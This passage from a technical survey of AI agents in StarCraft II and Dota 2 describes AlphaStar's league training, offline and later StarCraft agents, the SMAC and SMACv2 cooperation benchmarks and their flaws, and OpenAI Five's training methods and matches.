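where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C and k controls how strongly the hardest ones dominate. With k = 1, an agent that builds Void Rays in the example would play 53% of its games against Stalkers, 33% against other Void Rays and 13% against Immortals. With k = 2, Stalkers would take up 69%. An opponent that the agent always beats drops out.

### The league

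Choosing opponents well helps only if the right opponent exists. If no agent has learned to use Stalkers properly, Void Rays look unbeatable. Some strategies also take longer to learn, and agents abandon them before those strategies work well. The league therefore included exploiters, agents that were trained to expose weaknesses in others and didn't need to be good all-round players. DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player practise against one particular strategy.

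| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% past players with the hardest favoured, 15% past main exploiters and players it has forgotten how to beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, including easier past versions when the current ones are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
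| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating all of them in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

A frozen copy stops learning but stays available as an opponent, so a main agent has to keep beating tricks that an exploiter found weeks earlier. Training produced nearly 900 of these copies. The twelve learning agents each used 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's AI chips, for 44 days, for a total of 384 chips and about 17,000 chip-days. A finished agent needs only one consumer graphics card to play.

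The smaller experiments suggest how much this helped. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, almost level with the 1,540 of an agent that mixed self-play with the harder-opponent rule. The two agents differed much more in their worst results than in their ratings. Against whichever past version was hardest for each agent, the self-play agent won 46% of games on average over training, and the mixed agent won 71%. Adding main exploiters then raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

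Such cycles did occur in the finished league. Among its Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles involving at least one exploiter, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, which had improved more or less steadily.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind tested a preliminary version of AlphaStar in December 2018 against two professionals from Team Liquid, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. AlphaStar won both five-game series 5–0. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, the only setting for which DeepMind had trained the agents. The second series, against MaNa, was the better test because he specialises in Protoss, whereas TLO normally plays Zerg. DeepMind placed MaNa among the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

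DeepMind drew the agents for these matches from the league's equilibrium mixture and never used the same one twice, so a professional had little chance to study an opponent and adapt. AlphaStar also saw all visible units at once, without moving a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera, trained for seven days, lost an exhibition game to MaNa. The section on fair contests covers the dispute over AlphaStar's speed and view.

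### The anonymous ladder games

The 2019 version played all three races, used a camera and had a tighter limit on its actions. DeepMind entered it on Battle.net's European ranked ladder under anonymous accounts. The final agents played 30 games with each race.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating after imitation only | Final rating | Final games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
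| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three final ratings fall in the Grandmaster league. Under the researchers' approximation of Blizzard's rating model, a player rated r beats a player rated q with probability Φ((r − q)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Protoss agent is rated 440 points above the Zerg agent, so it would be expected to win about 78% of games between them. The researchers checked their method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got a rating of 6,334, compared with an average of 6,336 on Battle.net.

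The results for individual match-ups rest on very few games, so the Zerg agent's five wins in six games against Zerg don't show that it was strongest in that match-up. The overall ratings are more reliable because the final agents' accounts started from ratings that a half-trained version had earned in earlier games.

The ladder games also don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly, as Vinyals and colleagues note. An opponent who meets an unknown account once has no reason to look for its particular flaws, and DeepMind kept the accounts anonymous for that reason. MaNa said after the ladder games that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

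### Learning from recordings alone

Few laboratories could run a league of this size. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) turned the human recordings into a benchmark that costs much less to use. It tests offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of past games, though researchers may still run the game to measure how well the agent plays. The set contains about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22%, more than 30 years of play. A single agent has to learn all three races and ten maps.

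Offline learning is hard in StarCraft II because the recordings cover a tiny fraction of the possible actions. An agent may wrongly estimate that an action nobody tried is excellent, and it can't try the action to find out. Several methods that do well on smaller benchmarks failed here, and one of them, offline Q-learning, won no games against the Very Hard bot. This is the strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat. (A language-model agent in *Reflection of Episodes* (2025) has also beaten it, playing through text, an approach covered in a later section.)

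The methods that worked made only one round of improvement on human play. They first learned to imitate the players and to estimate, from any position, how often those players won. They then used this fixed estimate to favour better actions. When Mathieu and colleagues instead updated the estimate as the policy changed, the agent improved at first and then got worse.

| Agent | Lowest win rate against a reference agent | Elo | Win rate against the Very Hard bot |
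|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with a learned model and search during play | 50% | 1,578 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic, emphatic version | 43% | 1,563 | 97% |
| Offline actor-critic | 43% | 1,548 | 98% |
| Imitation, then further training on top players | 36% | 1,485 | 95% |
| Imitation only | 25% | 1,380 | 88% |
| AlphaStar's final version | 100% | 2,968 | 100% |

The benchmark defines "robustness", the second column, as one minus the lowest win rate, but the published scores match the lowest win rate itself. An actor-critic method trains a policy together with an estimate of who will win, and the emphatic version weights its updates differently to keep learning stable.

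The top three agents rank in opposite orders on the bot test and on Elo, because the bot is too weak to separate agents at this level. The bot is also a poor test of memory, which should matter under the fog of war. An imitation agent with no memory won 84% of its games against the bot, while one with the type of memory AlphaStar used won 70%. An agent with a transformer, another form of memory, won 89%, but only with twice the training.

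Training only on replays of players rated above 6,000 cut the win rate against the bot from 84% to 65%, because so few games remained. Training on all the replays and then briefly on wins by the best players raised the win rate to 89%. A random tenth of the replays worked nearly as well as the full set, so storage need not be an obstacle.

AlphaStar's final version is still almost 1,400 points ahead of the best offline agent. It had far more computing power and could learn by trying strategies in games, but the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed to the gap. AlphaStar Unplugged is much better suited to comparing ways of learning from recordings than to supporting claims about expert play.

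### Later systems against professionals

Other groups tried to get similar strength from smaller leagues. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reran AlphaStar's scheme at a reduced scale, and the agents kept improving but their strategies stayed narrow. It therefore trained separate imitation agents on games that featured particular units or strategies, and started exploiters from those. After 57 days, its agent won all 24 games against two players from the Master league, just below Grandmaster, and 11 out of 12 against two Grandmasters.

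Tencent's ROA-Star addressed AlphaStar's weakness against unusual strategies. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed AlphaStar's published ladder games and found that it lost easily to strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons next to the enemy base. AlphaStar seldom scouted well enough to see them coming. The team also reproduced AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent, because searching freely for a weakness had become too hard.

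ROA-Star gave most of its exploiters a fixed strategy to work on. Some took strategies with which the main agent was already winning and looked for flaws in the details of control. Others took strategies that the main agent executed badly, and learned to carry them out properly. The team also trained a network to guess what the opponent had hidden in the fog. Its error is the cross-entropy

H = −Σᵢ yᵢ log Pᵢ,

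where yᵢ is 1 for a true fact about the opponent and 0 for a false one, and Pᵢ is the probability the network gave it. Every 30 seconds the agent earned a reward for any fall in H, so it learned to send scouts where they would discover most. In a five-day experiment, adding the guessing network and this reward raised the win rate against one Stalker strategy from 22% to 52%. Against three other strategies the gain was 6 to 10 points.

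In the test against humans, players faced the same agent repeatedly, which they had not done on the ladder. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss players, each played ROA-Star 20 times in two sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings between games, and the team encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star started ahead of all three, but its win rate fell as they learned. It finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10, or 32 wins in 60 games. It also won three of five games against herO, who was then ranked second among Protoss players.

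Huang and colleagues call the agent superhuman, which is too strong for a near-even score against players outside the top fifteen, in one match-up and on one map. Their claim to have used "orders of magnitude less resources" than AlphaStar is also overstated. By their own figures, the main agent trained on roughly a quarter as many steps as AlphaStar's and used slightly more processor cores. The result is still valuable because none of the professionals found a reliable way to win, though each had 20 games to look for one.

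### What StarCraft II contributed

Researchers have measured circles of strategies in StarCraft II, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. A player can commit to a plan early and hide it, and an opponent who responds wrongly can lose the match. An agent with a high average can therefore still have one opponent it almost never beats, so StarCraft researchers began to report the worst result alongside the average. Dota 2 and Counter-Strike have nothing quite like these circles, and OpenAI Five reached the top of Dota 2 mostly through plain self-play. Benchmark users can still check for a weak matchup in any competitive game by testing an agent against opponents trained specifically to beat it.

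StarCraft II also has the best-developed public resources of the three games for learning from human play, since AlphaStar Unplugged adds fixed rules for using the game's recordings. To study cooperation, researchers have to divide a player's army among several agents, as in the small combat scenarios of the next section.

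## StarCraft combat scenarios as a test of cooperation

AlphaStar controls its whole army with one network, so its units don't have to predict what the others will do. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark in which each unit is a separate agent that sees only its own surroundings. A team of these agents fights a small battle against units controlled by the game's built-in bot, with no economy to run. SMAC has 14 such scenarios, and a team's score is the percentage of battles it wins, with a timeout counted as a loss.

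### Three Stalkers against five Zealots

In the scenario 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand and beat Stalkers at close range. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win only by "kiting", which means retreating so that the Zealots chase them, staying out of reach, and shooting the Zealots one at a time. A successful team continues this for at least 100 time steps.

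Each Stalker observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit within a radius of 9. A teammate outside that radius looks the same as a dead one. There are eleven actions: moving in one of four directions, stopping, attacking one of the five Zealots, and doing nothing, which is the only action available to a dead unit. A Stalker can attack only within a radius of 6, so it often sees an enemy that it can't yet shoot. SMAC also gives each agent a list of the currently legal actions.

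The team shares one reward, earning 1 point for each point of damage, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. SMAC then scales the total so that the maximum is around 20. A Zealot has 150 points of health and shield, so the five are worth 750 in damage and 50 in kills. The bonus for winning brings the total to 1,000, which SMAC divides by 50. After scaling, killing one Zealot earns 3.2 points and winning earns another 4. A team that kills four Zealots but loses the battle still earns 12.8 points out of 20.

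### Training together and acting separately

During training, the learning algorithm can use everything in the simulator, including the position of every unit and what every agent sees. In a test, each agent has to act only on its own current and remembered observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. It suits robots that can share data in a laboratory but not where they will work. The underlying problem is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

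A shared reward makes it hard to tell which agent's actions earned it. Suppose two Stalkers kill a Zealot while a third walks into a corner. All three receive 3.2 points, so the third may learn to walk into corners. Another Stalker might do no damage but make the kill possible by luring the Zealots away. The agents also keep changing as they learn, so an action that once worked may fail because a teammate now behaves differently.

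The algorithm could instead judge the team's actions as a whole, but there are too many combinations of actions. Three Stalkers that can each take eleven actions have 1,331 combinations between them. In the scenario with 27 Marines against 30, each Marine has 36 actions and the team has about 10⁴² combinations.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, found a compromise that became a standard method on SMAC. Each agent a has a network that estimates Qₐ, a score for each of its actions based only on what that agent has observed and done. A "mixing network" combines the scores of the chosen actions into Q_tot, an estimate of the team's total future reward. Training reduces the squared error

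(r + γ max Q′_tot − Q_tot)²,

where r is the shared reward just received, Q′_tot is the estimate at the next step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The error passes back through the mixing network and adjusts each agent's scores according to how much they affected the team's estimate.

The mixing network has to obey one rule:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a.

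Raising one agent's score can never lower the team's estimate, Q_tot. If each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the team therefore gets the combination with the highest Q_tot. The three Stalkers compare 11 actions each instead of 1,331 combinations. QMIX enforces the rule by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network. Another network sets those weights from the full state of the battle, so one agent's choice can matter more in some situations than in others. The agents don't need either network once training ends.

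Rashid and colleagues compared QMIX with a simpler method, VDN, which adds the agents' scores. In their two-player example, the first player chooses between two games. One always gives the team 7. In the other, each player picks A or B, and the team gets 0 if both pick A, 1 if they differ, and 8 if both pick B. No sum of two separate scores can match those rewards. The closest fit is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, so VDN values the best outcome at about 6.5 and chooses the first game, where the team gets 7. QMIX can represent the rewards exactly and chooses the second game, where the team gets 8.

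QMIX can't exactly represent a case where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. For example, when one shot will kill a weakened Zealot, a Stalker should fire at it only if its teammate doesn't. Even so, QMIX had the best overall results in 2019. It won 87% of battles in 3s_vs_5z, compared with 45% for agents that each learned independently.

### Winning with little more than a clock

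By 2022, tuned versions of QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every battle in most scenarios. MAPPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains each agent's policy with a value estimate based on the full state. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found that a team can win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, because each SMAC scenario starts with the same units in the same places and the bot attacks in much the same way. High scores alone therefore don't show that the methods had become good at cooperating.

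Ellis and colleagues trained agents that received only their own identity number, the current time step and the list of legal actions. With MAPPO, these clock-only agents did as well as agents with normal observations on several maps, including 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On others, such as 27m_vs_30m, they did clearly worse but still won often. The clock-only agents failed under both learning methods on only four maps: 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor.

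The agents could tell from the list of legal actions which enemies were within shooting range, but they had no information about anyone's health or about enemies they couldn't yet shoot. That is very little information for a benchmark meant to test decisions based on what each unit sees.

A second experiment hid all observations and trained a new network to predict QMIX's value estimates from the time step. For most of a battle, its error was only 5–10% of the average value. This is weaker evidence than the clock-only wins, because the expected future reward falls fairly predictably as a battle goes on, and the choice between two targets may still depend on a detail that barely changes the estimate.

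### The remedies in SMACv2

SMACv2, by Ellis and colleagues, changes the original benchmark in three ways. It draws each team's units at random from three types per race, with a 45% chance for each of two types and 10% for a special type. It randomises starting positions, either placing the armies as mirror images or surrounding the agents with enemies. It also gives each unit its sight and shooting ranges from the real game instead of uniform ones, with a minimum shooting range of 2. Agents that could see only the clock failed to learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map.

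Random starting positions had the clearest effect on difficulty. When the researchers removed them from the five-unit scenarios, MAPPO again won close to 100% of battles. Mixed unit types also made the task much harder, but the new ranges had only a small effect. Agents without memory did worse than agents with it, yet still learned reasonable policies. SMACv2 therefore mainly tests how well agents handle varied battles, and secondarily how well they remember what has gone out of sight.

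The same paper adds a harder version in which agents need information from their teammates. The first agent to see an enemy can keep seeing it, but in the recommended setting the others can't, even at close range. They have to infer where it is from their teammate's behaviour. At first this made little difference to win rates, because the list of legal actions revealed the hidden enemies. Once the researchers removed the list and added a sixth agent to face the five enemies, teams struggled when enemies were hidden but nearly solved some maps when they weren't. *Two-Bridge* (2026), which introduces another StarCraft II benchmark, objects that enemies are hidden by a random draw when they should be hidden by distance.

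### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The original maps are still in use, though some leave little room for improvement. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plain QMIX won 98.8% of battles on a three-against-three map in a lightweight remake of SMAC. On harder maps, win rates still differ between methods. The table compares QMIX's 2019 scores with those in *MAGIC* (2026), whose method rewards agents for influencing their teammates in useful ways. It also includes the clock-only results.

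| Scenario | Battle | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2026 | MAGIC, 2026 | Clock-only agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 8 units against the same 8 | 97% | 92% | 98% | As good as normal agents |
| MMM2 | 10 against 12 | 69% | 74% | 87% | Good with QMIX |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines against 6 | 70% | 79% | 96% | Failed |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 3% | 59% | 85% | Failed |
| corridor | 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 1% | 48% | 83% | Failed |
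| SMACv2 Protoss | 5 random units against 5 | – | 37% | 67% | Failed |

A gain on one of the last four rows is better evidence of cooperation than a gain on 3s5z, which agents can win while observing almost nothing. The size of MAGIC's lead is less certain. Ellis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that tuned versions of QMIX and MAPPO were already strong on every original scenario, so QMIX's 48% on corridor looks like a weak baseline.

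Standard methods have not solved SMACv2. *MASTARS* (November 2026) used QMIX to collect training data on it and reported win rates well short of 100%. Results for newer methods conflict. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method significantly outperformed every method it was compared with. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its new method earned slightly more reward than QMIX but won about as often. It argues that reward is the better measure because agents learn to maximise it. But a team can earn most of the reward in a lost battle, as the Stalker example shows, so the win rate is the better measure for anyone interested in winning.

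Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the scenario names match. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) ran SMACv2 battles but labelled them with the old SMAC names. SMAX, a faster remake that runs on graphics processors, gives half the reward for damage and half for winning (*Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, 2026). Training length varies too. Ellis and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, and MAPPO was still improving on some maps when they stopped, while *MA-JEPA* (2026) allows 100,000 steps on an easy SMAC map.

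Newer versions mostly change the opponent. *AVA* (2025) criticises both SMAC and SMACv2 for using an enemy that simply marches on the agents' starting point. According to *MARPO* (2025), SMAC-Hard adds several scripted opponents and switches between them at random. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-Hard with trained enemy teams, some of which the agents meet only in the test. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *StarCraft+* (2025), teams trained by different algorithms fight each other. These versions test whether a team can cope with an unfamiliar enemy, which random starting positions alone do not test.

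### Checking what a scenario needs

A scenario's name or description is poor evidence of which ability the scenario tests. The direct way to check is to remove that ability from the agents, retrain them and see whether their score falls.

| Ability | What to change | Result that counts against the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Using observations | Give agents only their number and a clock | They still win |
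| Memory | Use a network without memory | They win as often |
| Using teammates' information | Let every agent see what only one could see | They win no more often |
| Adapting to teammates | After training, swap in unfamiliar partners | Agents that scored well now fail |
| Adapting to opponents | Test against enemies kept out of training | Agents that scored well now fail |

The first check should also remove the list of legal actions and make illegal choices do nothing, as in the hidden-enemy version of SMACv2. In the memory check, the agent without memory should still receive the current time step. Otherwise, a network with memory might do better just because it can count time steps.

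If agents that see only the clock can win a scenario, it can be won without observing the battle. If they lose, observation may still be unnecessary, because the learning method may have failed. On 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi face 64 Zerglings, clock-only agents learned nothing with MAPPO but did well with QMIX. Researchers should try at least two methods before concluding that a scenario requires observation.

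*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows why agents should be tested with unfamiliar partners. Four agents had to predict one another's actions. Agents that could see nothing scored about 9, compared with 10 for the best sighted agents, because all the agents had settled into fixed habits. When the researchers replaced two agents with partners that followed a different routine, scores fell below 5 for both blind and sighted agents. Agents with memory did learn to predict such partners when they trained with them from the start, but the original task had given them no reason to learn this.

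Researchers can also measure what trained agents use. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, calculate

I(hᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are what agents i and j have observed and done, and aⱼ is agent j's next action. The quantity is zero if agent i's information doesn't help predict agent j's action once agent j's own information is known. To allow for estimation error, the researchers compare the result with the same calculation on shuffled actions.

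One study examined 37 scenarios from several benchmarks and found that memory significantly improved scores in only 16, including all 12 StarCraft-style maps, which came from SMAX. A teammate's information helped predict an agent's actions on six of nine maps in the style of the original SMAC and on two of three in the style of SMACv2. The SMACv2 redesign may therefore not have made agents depend more on each other's information, though three maps are too few to settle it. The measure also can't establish that one agent's information caused another's action.

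Retraining is more direct and often practical. A SMAC training run in 2019 took 8 to 16 hours on one consumer graphics card, so five clock-only runs would have taken less than four days.

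## What Dota 2 tests: long matches and teamwork

Dota 2 has five players on each side, so it tests cooperation without the need to split up an army. Most of what is known about AI in full-length team matches comes from OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, OG. It played a restricted version of the game, and OpenAI needed ten months and a great deal of computing power to train it.

### One network for five heroes

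Berner and colleagues used a copy of the same network to control each of the five heroes. The network is built around an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next and contains 84% of the roughly 159 million parameters. Each copy has its own memory and receives an extra input that identifies its hero.

The network receives data rather than a screen image. The data describe up to 189 units, including each one's position and its health over the last 16 steps. When an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the network still receives the last observation of that hero and how long ago it was made.

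For each action, the network picks a type, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and then a target. Teleporting across the map has a separate output for its target. Heroes teleport far less often than they fight, so with a shared output, the training signal from fights would have drowned out that from teleports.

The copies can't send each other messages, but the network compares a quarter of its processed input across all five copies and passes the largest values to each of them, so something that only one copy has observed can influence the others. Five people who meet for a match have no such connection and, unlike the copies, don't share one set of habits.

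### Learning from 20,000 decisions

OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO first estimates an action's advantage A, which is how much better things went than the network had expected. It then compares the action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that played the game:

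w = π_new(a | o₁, …, oₜ) / π_old(a | o₁, …, oₜ).

Training maximises the average of

min(wA, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" replaces any w below 0.8 with 0.8 and any w above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a hero had a 10% chance of casting a certain spell, cast it, and won the fight. PPO makes the spell more likely next time, but gains nothing by raising its probability above 12% on the strength of that game. One lucky fight therefore can't overturn the whole policy.

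A Dota 2 training game could take two hours, and OpenAI at first waited for it to finish before learning from it. By then the network had been updated thousands of times, and data from the old version was often useless or harmful. OpenAI switched to sending data during the game, in fragments of 256 decisions, or about 34 seconds of play. Most fragments end long before anyone wins, so training has to rely on the network's own estimate of future reward for the rest of the match.

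How far ahead the agent looks depends on γ, the discount factor that QMIX also uses. A reward that arrives k decisions later counts for only γᵏ of its value. Berner and colleagues express this as a time horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. OpenAI Five started with a horizon of one minute and ended with one of 14 minutes. With a three-minute horizon, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 4% of an immediate one. With 14 minutes, it counts for 49%.

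The researchers took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with several others. Agents with longer horizons beat the starting version more often. The gains shrank but continued up to the longest horizon tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. The agent could therefore learn from consequences that came several minutes after a decision.

Even 14 minutes is only about a third of a game, so OpenAI also rewarded progress during the match. The table lists some of these rewards.

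| Event | Reward | Heroes who receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | All five |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | All five |
| Destroying the outermost tower in a lane | 2.25 | All five |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero who gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

Two adjustments keep these rewards in line with winning. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so a hero gains nothing when both sides collect gold at the same rate. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes grow stronger over a match and late fights would otherwise dominate training. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth about 1.3 and a win is still worth 5.

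In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for the result of the game. They measured skill on the TrueSkill scale, where random play scores 0 and a gap of 8.3 points means the better agent wins about 80% of games. The agent reached 155, well above a handwritten bot at about 105, but learned much more slowly than one with the full set of rewards. The version that beat OG scored 254. An agent can therefore learn to play competently without intermediate rewards, but OpenAI did not train one to professional level that way.

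Exploration was another difficulty. Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team, killed the early agents every time, so they learned to stay away and never discovered the benefits of killing it. OpenAI varied Roshan's health at random between zero and full, which sometimes made it easy to kill. OpenAI also randomised the heroes' starting strength and items.

OpenAI Five trained against a simpler set of opponents than AlphaStar's league, with no exploiters. It played 20% of its games against older versions of itself, and version i was chosen with a probability proportional to e^(qᵢ), where qᵢ was that version's score. The score fell whenever the current agent beat that version, so versions that no longer posed a challenge were chosen less and less often.

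Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five did not learn by imitating human games. The only human data were statistics on which items players usually buy for each hero, which OpenAI used to vary purchases in training. Human knowledge also shaped the system through the list of rewards, which team members wrote from their own experience of Dota 2, and through scripts that handled several decisions the network never learned to make.

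### Team spirit

In SMAC, every agent receives the whole team's reward, so a Stalker can be rewarded for walking into a corner while others fight. OpenAI dealt with this problem by changing how much the heroes shared as training went on. It called the sharing weight "team spirit" and wrote it as τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ by itself and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

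Suppose one hero earns a reward of 10, the other four earn nothing, and τ is 0.3. The average is 2, so the earner receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which still adds up to 10. At τ = 0, the earner keeps everything, and a hero who stood back to let a teammate take the gold gets nothing. At τ = 1, all five receive 2.

OpenAI ultimately wanted full reward sharing because the team wins or loses together. But a low τ gives each agent clearer feedback on its own actions early in training. In short experiments, τ = 0 worked best at the very start, and 0.5 overtook it once the agents had some skill. OpenAI Five's τ rose from 0.3 to 1 over its training.

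Berner and colleagues looked for signs of a shared plan by training small extra networks to predict, from each hero's memory, whether that hero would soon help destroy a given building. In several attacks during the first game against OG, the predictions for all five heroes were high, and all five took part. In a few others, the predictions excluded one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map. The copies' assessments of the situation were therefore at least compatible.

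Working with strangers is a harder test. OpenAI (2019) let people control some of the heroes, although it had trained the network only alongside copies of itself. Testers reported feeling supported by their teammates and learning from them. The public later played more than 35,000 of these cooperative games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Testers' impressions don't show whether the network adapted to its human partners or played as usual. Measuring that would require comparing its win rates with familiar and unfamiliar partners.

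### Surgery on a trained network

An agent that plays people has to keep up with Valve's new versions of Dota 2, and OpenAI was also still adding items, actions and observations. Retraining from scratch after every change would have been too slow and expensive, so OpenAI developed methods, which it called "surgery", for altering a trained network without losing its skill.

The basic aim is that the new policy π̂ should initially behave exactly like the old one:

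π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o.

Suppose part of the network computes y = Wx from its inputs x, and OpenAI wants to add new inputs x′, such as the time until certain monsters appear. It gives the new inputs weights of zero, so the output is still Wx + 0 × x′ = y. Further training moves these weights away from zero if the new information helps. To add new units inside the network, OpenAI gave their incoming connections random weights and their outgoing connections weights of zero, so the new units had no effect on later layers at first.

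Some changes to the network can't preserve the agent's behavior exactly. In August 2018 OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, whose output feeds back into itself. New units with zero weights would all have stayed identical, and large random weights would have disrupted the agent's play. OpenAI used small random weights, the largest that didn't noticeably reduce the agent's skill.

OpenAI had to introduce new actions gradually. "Buyback" lets a dead hero pay gold to return immediately, and a script originally decided when to use it. When OpenAI let the network decide in all games at once, it used buyback badly, and the rest of its strategy began adapting to games full of wasted buybacks. OpenAI then gave the network control of buyback in a growing share of training games, from 0% to 100%, and reduced the share if skill fell.

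OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months. To check the method, it then trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Surgery saved a lot of time, since twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months, but it left the agent that beat OG much weaker than one OpenAI could have trained from scratch.

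The order of changes can matter too. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where either team can pick it up. In a retraining attempt with the item available from the start, agents got worse as they began to use it. The original OpenAI Five run introduced it only after team spirit reached 1, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this is why that run didn't have the same problem.

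### What the training cost

By the match against OG, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² calculations. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations a second for a day. This total counts only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the spending. Another 30% went on graphics processors that chose the heroes' actions, 30% on ordinary processors that ran the game, and 10% on everything else. At its peak, the system used 1,536 graphics processors for the updates alone and 172,800 ordinary processors for the game.

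OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, while a person who practises ten hours a day for ten years gets about four years of play. Adding machines speeds up training, but less than proportionally. In early training, learning from eight times as much data per update made progress only about 2.5 times as fast.

### From one-on-one to the world champions

OpenAI began with a one-on-one bot, which beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage in August 2017. One-on-one play rewards exact timing. OpenAI reported that its best bot could land the killing blow on about 97 of a possible 101 creeps in ten minutes on an empty lane, while its handwritten bot managed 70.

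The table lists OpenAI Five's matches against strong teams, from Berner and colleagues.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Length of wins (minutes) | Length of losses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Match commentators | 2–1 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17 | 49, 39 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | – | 52, 46 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 | – |
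| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24 to 28 | – |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 | – |
| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38, 21 | – |

In August 2018, all of the agent's wins took 25 minutes or less and all of its losses took more than 35. Berner and colleagues describe the early agent as relying on large group fights, so it won quickly if they went well and couldn't recover if they didn't. In October it won two games that lasted more than 48 minutes, so it had also learned to play the later stages.

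Until shortly before the August 22 match, the rules had also given each hero its own invulnerable courier, a small unit that carries items from the shop. In the normal game, the whole team shared one courier, which could be killed. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the constant supply of healing items had let the heroes keep attacking when they would normally have returned to base. OpenAI changed to a single courier six days before publishing those results. It blamed the two losses on too little training, software faults and the remaining scripts, and didn't think the courier change had caused them.

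The later improvement came mainly from more training, which used eight times as much computing by OpenAI's count. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost in August. That figure overstates the improvement, because both versions played under the newest rules, which the older one had never trained on.

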